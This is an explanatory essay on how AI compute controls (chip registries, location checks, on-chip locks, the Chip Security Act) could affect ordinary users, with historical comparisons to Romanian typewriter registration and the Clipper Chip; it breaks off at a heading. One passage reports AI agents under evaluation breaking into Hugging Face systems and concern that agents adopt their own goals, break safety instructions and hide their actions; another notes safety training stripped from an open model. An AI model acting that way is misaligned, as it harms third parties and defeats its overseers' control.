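# How controls on AI could restrict the use of computers and communication: mechanisms, precedents and safeguards

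## What AI control regimes are and how they reach ordinary computer users

An AI control regime is a set of rules and enforcement powers that limits who may build, release or use artificial intelligence systems, or the chips they run on. The mildest rules require developers to tell the government about very large projects, while the strictest proposals would ban some systems outright and imprison anyone who builds them. Most of these rules apply to a small number of companies, but ordinary people use the same kinds of computers and networks for work, correspondence and politics. Critics fear that controls on AI will end up restricting those uses too. They are concerned about an authoritarian effect, meaning a restriction on people's use of digital tools that rests on official discretion, escapes independent review, or gives officials something to use against critics and rivals.

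The first such rules were narrow. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists three. To hold back Chinese AI, the Biden administration imposed export controls on the most advanced AI chips, requiring a government licence to send them abroad. An executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, a threshold no model had yet passed. The European Union's AI Act put extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, of which there were three or four at the time.

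### What governments can control

AI models are trained and run on AI chips, which are processors designed for the calculations involved. Data centres hold thousands of these chips, and many developers rent them from a cloud company instead of buying their own. Training adjusts a huge collection of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The research papers and code that explain how to build and run models circulate separately.

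A government can intervene at any of these points. It can license chip sales, keep a register of chips, inspect data centres, or require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities (often called "know your customer"). It can require companies to get approval before they release a model. It can also forbid people in advance from publishing weights or research, which lawyers call a prior restraint.

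Ordinary people are more likely to notice a rule when it applies closer to the finished product. Most don't notice export licences for data-centre chips, because hardly anyone buys those chips for home use, but they do see an identity check when they log in. Rules on releasing models determine which models people can use at all, and rules on model weights could determine whether a program already on someone's laptop is legal.

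### Why governments want control

The newest evidence on cyberattacks comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a paper by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. It describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not have got the same attack just by asking. The result matters more as evidence of what could happen if someone removes the safeguards or steals the models' weights.

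The evidence on biology is weaker. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give such help. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, highlights the report's caveat that making such weapons involves practical obstacles a chatbot does not remove, and that the added real-world risk remains very uncertain. Even so, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists as a credible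 concern.

Governments also worry about loss of control. A UN scientific panel uses the term to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The panel's 40 experts examined the case. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the graver concern is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

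The controls a government wants will depend heavily on which explanation it accepts. If the trouble was poor security, better practice inside a few companies may be enough, but if it lies in how developers train agents, the government has a reason to supervise training. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

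### Why compute is the favoured lever

Training a model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or compute, which engineers measure as the total number of arithmetic operations performed (FLOP). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through compute. To show why compute matters, it notes that the amount behind notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. It then describes four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients.

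The compute behind a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) is detectable because it requires tens of thousands of chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. Satellite images can usually reveal such a site, but not what the computers inside are doing. Learning that requires the owner to monitor customers' activity and report it, which raises the first privacy concern.

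Computing power is also excludable, because whoever has the chip can stop everyone else from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. And one user's calculations leave less capacity for another's. A published algorithm has neither feature, since people can copy it endlessly at almost no cost.

Compute can be measured, so a law can state a threshold as a number. Officials can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Nobody has a comparable measure for researchers' talent, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may govern people's skills and associations.

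The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. A government can therefore influence nearly everyone who wants to train a large model by influencing one of these firms.

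Sastry and colleagues rate the ingredients, and the finished model, as follows. The ratings are their judgements and not measurements.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
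| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The bottom row shows why controls early in the chain are preferred. Few organisations can produce a frontier model, but a single copy may run on a few dozen chips, and copies can spread anywhere through theft or downloading. To control use after that point, a state would have to watch an enormous number of machines, so controls on large data centres are an alternative to controls on everybody's computer. Sastry and colleagues consider it neither feasible nor desirable to regulate every instance of a model's use.

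### How rules for data centres could reach a laptop

The figures support that argument, at least at the outset. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up about 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. The 2023 executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers who rented enough compute to train a 10^26-operation model. That much compute would have cost them at least $100 million, more than any student or small business spends.

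The gap between industrial and personal computing may narrow, however, because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations each year, and better chips make each operation cheaper. Whether controls then reach ordinary machines depends on which risk the regulator wants to prevent. A regulator concerned only with the most capable models can keep its threshold high and even raise it as those models grow, but one concerned with a fixed danger, such as help with a pathogen, has to cover smaller and smaller computers. The 2023 order already set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequence data, at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

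Hardware could also blur the line, since someone could in principle link many gaming processors to train a model, with some loss of performance. Small changes to a published model can also matter a good deal. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with $200 and one graphics processor. Rules about large data centres do not cover work on that scale, so a government determined to prevent it would have to look at the weights or the user.

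Sastry and colleagues describe several dangers of government control over compute. People now use computers in almost every part of life, from health to politics, so monitoring computation can expose private matters. The wrong people could gain control of a mechanism for disabling chips remotely. Control over compute was still fairly widely distributed when they wrote, and they warn that centralizing it further would give companies a reason to capture the regulator and officials a means of suppressing dissent, and that compute governance could "entrench authoritarian regimes".

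The warning is more credible because it comes from people who favour governing compute and propose guardrails for it. But it is a forecast, which they support with general scholarship on centralised power because there was little experience of compute controls to draw on in early 2024. Several of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI. In a summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, four of the group, including Heim and Anderljung, call suspicion for that reason "healthy" and concede that "some things are better ungoverned."

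### Three claims that critics run together

"AI controls lead to authoritarianism" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that rules aimed at AI developers also burden ordinary users, even when regulators mean no harm. A limit on how chips connect to one another, meant to prevent giant clusters, might slow unrelated scientific work. A safeguard that stops a model from helping an attacker may also stop it from helping someone defend a hospital's network. Evidence for this claim would be expense and inconvenience among people whom nobody meant to regulate.

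A much more serious charge is political use, in which officials turn the controls against opponents. Heavy spillover can occur without political use, as when tedious paperwork falls on everyone alike. Political use can also occur with little spillover. A power that covers only five companies may be very effective against one of them, and the US government's June 2026 order against the AI developer Anthropic has made that more than a theoretical worry. A charge of political use requires evidence about whom officials targeted and why.

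The remaining claim is that controls introduced for an emergency outlive it. The Biden-era rules offer mixed evidence. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, about fifteen months after Biden signed it, but the chip export controls survived the change of administration in altered form. A related worry is function creep, the use of a power or a store of data for purposes other than the one that justified it. A register that lasts for decades gives more governments the chance to find a new use for it.

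All three are part of the dispute over a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on superintelligent systems and an enforced halt to advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and review processes in place. Individuals who violated it could face 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems after the halt, and that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

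Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman replied within days in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They object to an "indeterminate" pause and to an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech. The sponsors' summary clearly supports the first objection, since it ties the end of the pause to a condition and gives no date. The second depends on how the agency would use its power, and the evidence does not yet support the label "authoritarianism".

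### Thierer's historical thesis

Thierer set out the broader argument behind that reply in June 2026, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that every major technological revolution, especially in information and communications technology, eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. Advocates of control, he says, always claim that such a powerful technology needs central management, or even public ownership, to protect safety, security or jobs, or to share the wealth fairly. He holds that the history of such control shows serious dangers for competition, innovation and speech.

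He mainly objects to public ownership of AI companies, such as the 50% stake in large ones that Sanders proposed and the shares that Trump administration officials reportedly discussed taking. He accepts generally applicable regulation and broad-based taxes as more sensible answers.

Someone has called for control of nearly every new technology. It is more useful to ask whether governments then obtained the powers, whom they used them against, and whether they ever gave them up. Past attempts to register machines, build official access into chips, identify users and license publication provide cases to examine. The familiar argument for control may also be correct this time, because AI, unlike a printing press, can break into a company's network by itself.

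### Five questions to put to every control

The scope of a control mainly affects how far it spills over into activities it wasn't aimed at, while how easily it can be reversed mainly affects whether it becomes permanent. How easily officials could use a control for political ends depends largely on how much discretion they have, how much they can keep secret, and whether courts can review their decisions.

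1. How wide is its scope? A high threshold leaves home users alone for as long as it stays high. Sanders and Casar would ban any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" superhuman capabilities, so a model's legality could turn on what somebody else might do to it.

2. How much discretion do officials have? A number of operations leaves them little room. The bill's definition also covers systems able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", and "undermining" is a word that officials could stretch.

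3. Is it secret? Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI and chose not to release it. There can be security reasons for such a choice. Outsiders nonetheless cannot check whether officials apply an unpublished standard evenly.

4. Can a court review it? The new agency in the Sanders–Casar bill would have a board of expert advisers, but advisers cannot overturn a decision. American courts ordinarily can, although they often defer to the executive on national security.

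5. Can it be reversed? A president can end a reporting duty with a signature, whereas a lock built into millions of chips stays there until people replace the chips. Irreversibility counts on the other side too. Nobody can recall model weights after the public has downloaded them, and that is the best reason for restricting some releases beforehand.

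## Registering and tracking machines

In 1983 Romania's communist government made people register their typewriters with the police. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* reported that the decree took effect on 28 April, applied to all citizens, and was officially meant to stop anti-communist leaflets. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) noted that new restrictions on copying machines came in the same spring.

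The decree required owners to get permission to keep a typewriter, as well as to register it. They had to apply to the militia, as Romanians called the police, and hand in a sample of the machine's type. The militia wanted a new sample each year and another after any repair. It could refuse people with a criminal record and anyone it thought a danger to public order or state security. A government that regarded criticism as a danger to the state could use that second ground against any critic. The decree also banned owners from lending their typewriters, since the type sample would have linked a page typed on a borrowed machine to its owner instead of the person who typed it.

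The samples were useful because no two mechanical typewriters print quite alike. Metal letters wear down, chip and slip out of line, so one machine prints its "e" slightly too high and another leaves a gap in the tail of its "g". An investigator could compare the faults in an anonymous leaflet with the samples on file, and a match led to the registered owner. The militia kept asking for new pages because the faults change with use and a repair can remove them. The file could also deter people without producing a match, because all registered owners knew their samples were on file.

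Photocopies carry fewer such marks, and the Soviet authorities concentrated on controlling access to copiers. Institutions kept the machines in locked rooms and logged who copied what. Dissidents kept using a slower method, retyping banned books through layers of carbon paper. The government relaxed the rules only in the last years of the Soviet Union.

Democracies have a version of the type sample too. Many colour laser printers add a pattern of pale yellow dots, too faint to notice, to every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, decoded the pattern from one Xerox model and found that it recorded the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number. Manufacturers had added the dots to help investigators trace counterfeit money, but they also appear on ordinary letters and leaflets. In 2017 outside researchers read the dots on a secret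 American intelligence document that a news site had published. The dots could have identified the source, but there is no evidence that they did. The FBI said it found the leaker through office records of who had printed the document.

### How a chip registry works

A printer's serial number can be traced to a person only if someone recorded who bought the printer. A registry of AI chips would keep such a record for each chip. The designer would give every chip a unique number, ideally backed by a secret cryptographic key inside the chip, because anyone can copy a number from a label. When the company sold a chip, it would report the buyer and the place of installation. Each later owner would report a resale, a move or a breakdown. Without these reports, a smuggler could ship a working chip abroad and claim it had been scrapped. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the chips in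 the racks with the registry. If a chip were missing, they would begin their inquiries with its last recorded owner.

A registry records who owns how much computing power, where it is and who supplied it. The state can use these records to estimate what an owner could do with the chips. For example, ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 290 days to reach the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The registry wouldn't show what the owner had used the chips for, such as training a model or forecasting the weather.

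### How signal delay reveals a location

Inspections take staff, and a smuggler can move chips between visits. Using signal delay to check a chip's location costs less. According to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, the chip would exchange data with a remote server over a secure channel, and the server would estimate the chip's location from the travel time. In a typical design, the server sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The signature shows which chip answered. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

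No signal can outrun light, which covers about 300,000 km in a second. The greatest possible distance is the speed multiplied by the round-trip time, divided by two because the signal goes out and back. For a round trip of 2 milliseconds:

- at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 300 km
- through glass fibre, where light travels about a third more slowly, 200,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 200 km

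Cables bend, and network equipment takes time to pass a message on, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. A circle with a radius of 200 km covers about 126,000 square km, roughly the area of Greece. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, similarly judged that the method would locate chips at the country level.

The time a chip takes to reply to a server can prove that the chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because its owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A location check should therefore test whether the chip replies quickly enough to show that it is somewhere it is allowed to be. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km, which rules out the Chinese mainland. Location is harder to verify in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, because a 2-millisecond reply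 could come from either side.

The method can fail if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another device close to the server. It can also fail if the chip is unplugged and doesn't respond. A regulator then has to decide whether the chip was smuggled or there was a power cut.

The exchange contains a random number and a signature, which look the same whether the chip is training a model, rendering a film or idle. Repeated checks would also show when the chip was switched on and connected, but not what program it was running, what data it was processing or who was using it. Monitoring workloads would require a separate function with access to what the chip computes.

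### What the US Chip Security Act would require

Congress is considering a law that would combine location checks with a registry of exported chips to stop smuggling to China and other adversaries. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled".

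*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites analysts who believe that over a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. It also reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Tracking Nvidia's exports would do little about such purchases from TSMC.

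Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the original bill in *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). Thirteen months later, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a milder version to the annual defence bill.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Exported chips and computers in the high-performance export-control categories | Similar categories, but only products designed or marketed for data centres |
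| Check | Location verification for every covered chip | Site audits, company attestations, timed signals or another method the Commerce Secretary accepts |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Reporting diversion | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks |
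| Further chip functions | Study within one year; the Secretary must require any additions judged appropriate | Study within two years; the Secretary may require them |
| Registry | Commerce may record each chip's location and end-user | The same, with power to demand information from more companies |

Negotiation weakened the reporting duty in stages. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), still required a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, but by June reporting was optional.

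The data-centre exclusion matters most to ordinary users. Export rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores about 5,300, so Nvidia had to make a slower version for China. The 2025 bill adopted the export category with no exception for gaming, and would have required location verification on exported cards of that class. The 2026 text leaves out anything not designed or marketed for data centres. It doesn't name gaming cards, but on its ordinary meaning it excludes them, however many a buyer uses together.

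Officials could not bring those cards back under the rule on their own, because the amendment requires the Secretary to keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-centre products. The amendment also exempts all chips inside the United States, so an American's home computer is excluded on both grounds.

### Further functions and official discretion

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the 2025 bill, originally planned to go beyond tracking with rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Such a lock would resemble the Clipper Chip, the American government's 1990s plan for official access to encrypted communications, more than a list of typewriters. The bill did not require a lock, but it called for a study that would examine ways to verify workloads and to change how illicitly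 acquired chips function.

The 2026 text drops both items from the study but keeps a general instruction to examine any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Under the June wording, nothing in the section may be read as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms such as a kill switch. This does not ban the Secretary from requiring them, and the amendment leaves officials' other export-control powers untouched. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, therefore overstates the wording when it says in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

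Officials would have a good deal of discretion, though none has yet had the chance to abuse it. They could add countries to the list of forbidden destinations and vary the checks by region or "by party", meaning by company. A favoured exporter might only have to sign a form while its rival faced constant audits. The text bases these differences on national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion, which are broad grounds.

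Independent review looks weak under the amendment, which borrows two parts of the 2018 export-control law. One keeps much of the information that companies supply confidential, which protects chip owners but makes it hard to see whether officials treat them alike. The other exempts decisions from the usual statute on administrative procedure, including its provisions for court review, though companies could still bring constitutional claims. The amendment sets no date for deleting the registry.

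### Supporters, opponents and the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. The week before, prosecutors announced the indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, whom they accuse of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

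Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military. FDD Action, a national-security lobby group, also urged a yes vote in *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act, and Other Measures* (2026). Six companies that track sensitive shipments signed a letter of support, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though they could gain customers from such a law.

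One reason the 2025 bill gives for tracking chips is that officials could let more countries buy them if they could verify where the chips are. Tracking would replace a less targeted restriction only if the government relaxed its licensing, which neither version of the bill requires.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately said that chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, so his account is at most weak evidence.

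Security is the more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit in the systems that use the chips. This risk applies to the timed signals, which need software on or near the chip. It barely applies to an auditor counting serial numbers, and the 2026 text allows audits as an alternative.

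The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version of the bill would require the equivalent of 10 more full-time staff and $12 million through 2031, and that very few additional people would face penalties. A staff of that size could not run anything like a police registry of the population, although a computerised list can grow without many more staff.

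The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the move to add three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the defence bill. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within the week. Negotiators had softened another of the three measures, so the June wording on chip tracking may not be final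 either.

### How far the typewriter comparison holds

Police registration in Romania and the proposed American registry both tie a machine to a named holder and make that holder responsible for it. Romania's decree also shows how a list becomes a means of control once officials can refuse permission on vague grounds. Export licensing already gives officials that power, whether or not Congress creates the registry.

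The owners are very different, however. A teacher or a priest might have had a typewriter at home, whereas a data-centre AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and usually belongs to a company or a large institution. Foreign firms and universities that depend on American chips, and anyone who rents computing power from them, would have the most to fear from misuse of the registry.

The connection to speech is even weaker. Romanian police could trace a leaflet to its author. A paragraph from an AI model doesn't show which chip produced it, and one rented chip may serve thousands of people in a day. If anyone has their names, it is the cloud company, in its records. Printer dots are much closer to the Romanian samples because they identify the machine on the page itself.

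The comparison would be stronger if a later law covered consumer hardware or domestic chips, or linked the registry to records of who uses each machine. The 2025 bill shows that the gaming exclusion was not part of the original plan. Some supporters already see another use for the data. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise and wants the Act enforced sooner, argues that Commerce should have to keep the registry because it could later help verify an international AI treaty, which might limit chip clusters.

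## Locks and monitors built into chips

Officials can use a registry to find out who has a chip, but the owner can still run anything on it. Some researchers would rather build the rules into the hardware, so that a chip records its work or stops when its permission runs out. This would weaken an owner's position in a dispute with the authorities. A company accused of breaking a registry rule can keep using its computers while it argues its case, but not if its chips have locked.

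*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of controlling AI computing and rates how close each is to use. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a working system or prototype exists, "near-term" if engineers could build one without new research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if nobody has a clear plan for building it. The ratings are based on published work, so they could miss a prototype that a chip company has not disclosed.

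| Control | Information it uses | Who decides | What happens to the user | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage log | Counts of operations, memory use and data traffic | Whoever may read the log, such as a regulator | Nothing at first, perhaps questions or a penalty later | Requires R&D |
| Workload classification | Power draw, network traffic, processor activity | The cloud company, applying its own or a regulator's definition | A flagged job may bring questions or a suspended account | Currently deployable with cooperative customers, near-term against evasion |
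| Expiring licence | A signed renewal, sometimes a running total of use | Whoever holds the signing key | The chip slows down or stops if no renewal arrives | Near-term with existing security features, requires R&D against determined attackers |
| Remote disabling | The chip's identity, perhaps its location | The key holder, or a government that can give it orders | The chip slows down or stops | Requires R&D, and speculative politically |

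### Logs and classifiers

Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips, but an inspector could not rely on those counts. Engineers added the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, the low-level code that runs the device, so the chip's owner might alter the record. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop proper metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough.

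Cloud companies can classify workloads on existing chips without reading customers' data. They can train a program on records of past jobs to recognise the pattern that AI training leaves in power draw and network traffic. Such programs have reached 95% accuracy in tests, though nobody has systematically tried them on customers who disguise their work.

A program that accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 jobs in every 1,000 are training runs that a regulator cares about, and the program misclassifies 5% of each kind of job. It would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 of the other 990 jobs. A climate scientist or a bank might then have to explain their computing to the cloud company. This would be a nuisance if a flag led to a phone call, but a serious burden if it suspended the account.

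### Licences and off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design for a lock. The design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. A block produces a random number, which the licensing authority signs with its secret key and sends back. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry and, if the signature is valid, tops up an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block introduces errors that make the chip useless.

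Petrie uses so many blocks because disabling them all would be impractical for an attacker. 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million transistors, only 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 per block is enough once engineers add defences against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

With this kind of lock, the chips stop without any order if the authority goes bankrupt, loses its key or falls behind with its paperwork, just as they would after a deliberate refusal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also concedes that faults in the blocks could prevent legitimate use. A gentler scheme from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari describes, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance, so a job that normally takes a day would take more than three months. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand,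 which unlocks processor features for paying customers.

The authority can use the same system to disable a particular owner's chips remotely, by withholding renewals from chips that are found in the wrong country or fail a location check. Some designs also blow microscopic fuses inside a chip when they detect tampering, so a false alarm could destroy a working chip. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is political, because few states would want another government to control whether their data centres run.

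Attackers might also take over the controls. Opening chips one at a time in a laboratory is slow even for a state, so Ansari worries more about someone inserting a flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect a whole production run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" in on-chip verification and warns that correcting a bad design could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

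### The Clipper Chip

The US government has tried before to put official access into a chip. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls. Blaze, then a young researcher at the company, recounts what followed in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Officials feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative chip that gave police access to calls. AT&T agreed to switch to the new chip and recalled the original devices. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the replacements at more than $1,000 each.

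The White House announced the Clipper Chip on 16 April 1993. Its use was voluntary, but officials hoped that government purchases would make it the standard, and they offered manufacturers easier export licences for it than for other strong encryption.

Two Clipper telephones would agree on a fresh 80-bit key for each call. Before the conversation started, each chip also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the call's key, encrypted with another key unique to the chip (80 bits), the chip's serial number (32 bits) and a checksum for detecting errors or tampering (16 bits). A "family key" common to all the chips encrypted the whole block. To listen in, investigators would:

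1. record the call and the access field, and decrypt the field with the family key
2. read the serial number and send it, with proof of legal authority, to the two agencies that held that chip's key in escrow, meaning in safekeeping
3. combine the agencies' two halves to rebuild the chip's key
4. use it to decrypt the call's key, and then the call

The two holders were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. Neither could work out a key from its own half. Suppose the key is 1011. A computer picks a random first half, say 0110, and makes the second half by writing 1 where the key and the first half differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. Anyone with both halves can reverse this step to recover the key, but each half alone is a random string.

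*Key Escrowing Today*, a September 1994 paper by Denning and Smid, described the programme's safeguards. Smid managed the programme at NIST, and Denning had reviewed it for the government. A government attorney had to confirm each wiretap, the people who programmed the chips could not hold keys, and investigators had to erase a key when their authority expired. In the early months the agencies kept the key halves on floppy disks in safes, and they had not yet released any for use.

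The government kept the encryption method, Skipjack, secret because publishing it would have let people build compatible devices without the access field. Since the public could not examine the method, the government asked five outside experts, including Denning, to do so. They found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut.

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only 2 of the 320 comments NIST received on the Clipper chip were favourable. A trade group of 26 large computer companies, including AT&T, criticised the plan, and more than 50,000 people signed an electronic petition against it. The campaign group EPIC dates the chip's formal adoption to 4 February 1994. Its file on the chip includes Attorney General Janet Reno's procedures for releasing keys in both criminal and national-security cases. In a March 1994 poll, 80% of Americans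 surveyed opposed the chip.

Blaze found the flaw that spring, using a computer card the NSA had given him to experiment with. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid access field, but it didn't have the sender's unique key, so it could not check whether the field held the call's key. It could verify only the 16-bit checksum, which a random field has one chance in 65,536 of passing. Blaze had a computer try random fields until the card accepted one. A user who did this kept the strong encryption, and the police recovered nothing useful.

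Denning and Smid estimated that the search took about 42 minutes. They argued that the search was impractical for telephone calls, because AT&T's device cut off the attempt long before it could finish, and that later cards would lock after too many failures. Both points were fair, although a 42-minute delay matters little for an email.

Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy both cite the episode as an argument against chip controls. The Center wrongly describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the back door. Blaze's attack let users escape surveillance but did not let outsiders listen to anyone.

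*The New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page. Kehl and colleagues call it the final blow, but Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed anyway. A database of everybody's keys would have attracted thieves, and Clipper required costly hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, conclude that the industry's fear of losing foreign sales was decisive. Their evidence is thin, because they interviewed only about a dozen participants more than 20 years afterwards, but it supports Blaze's view that the market mattered more than the technical flaw. AT&T's telephone was the only full product to use the system. The government proposed several replacements, some with private companies holding the keys, before giving up at the end of the decade.

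The police had warned that they would lose evidence. Blaze reports that in 2010 investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps and that it never stopped them from getting what they needed. Those figures predate automatic encryption on smartphones, so they are weak evidence of how encryption affects police work now.

### Would AI chip controls repeat it?

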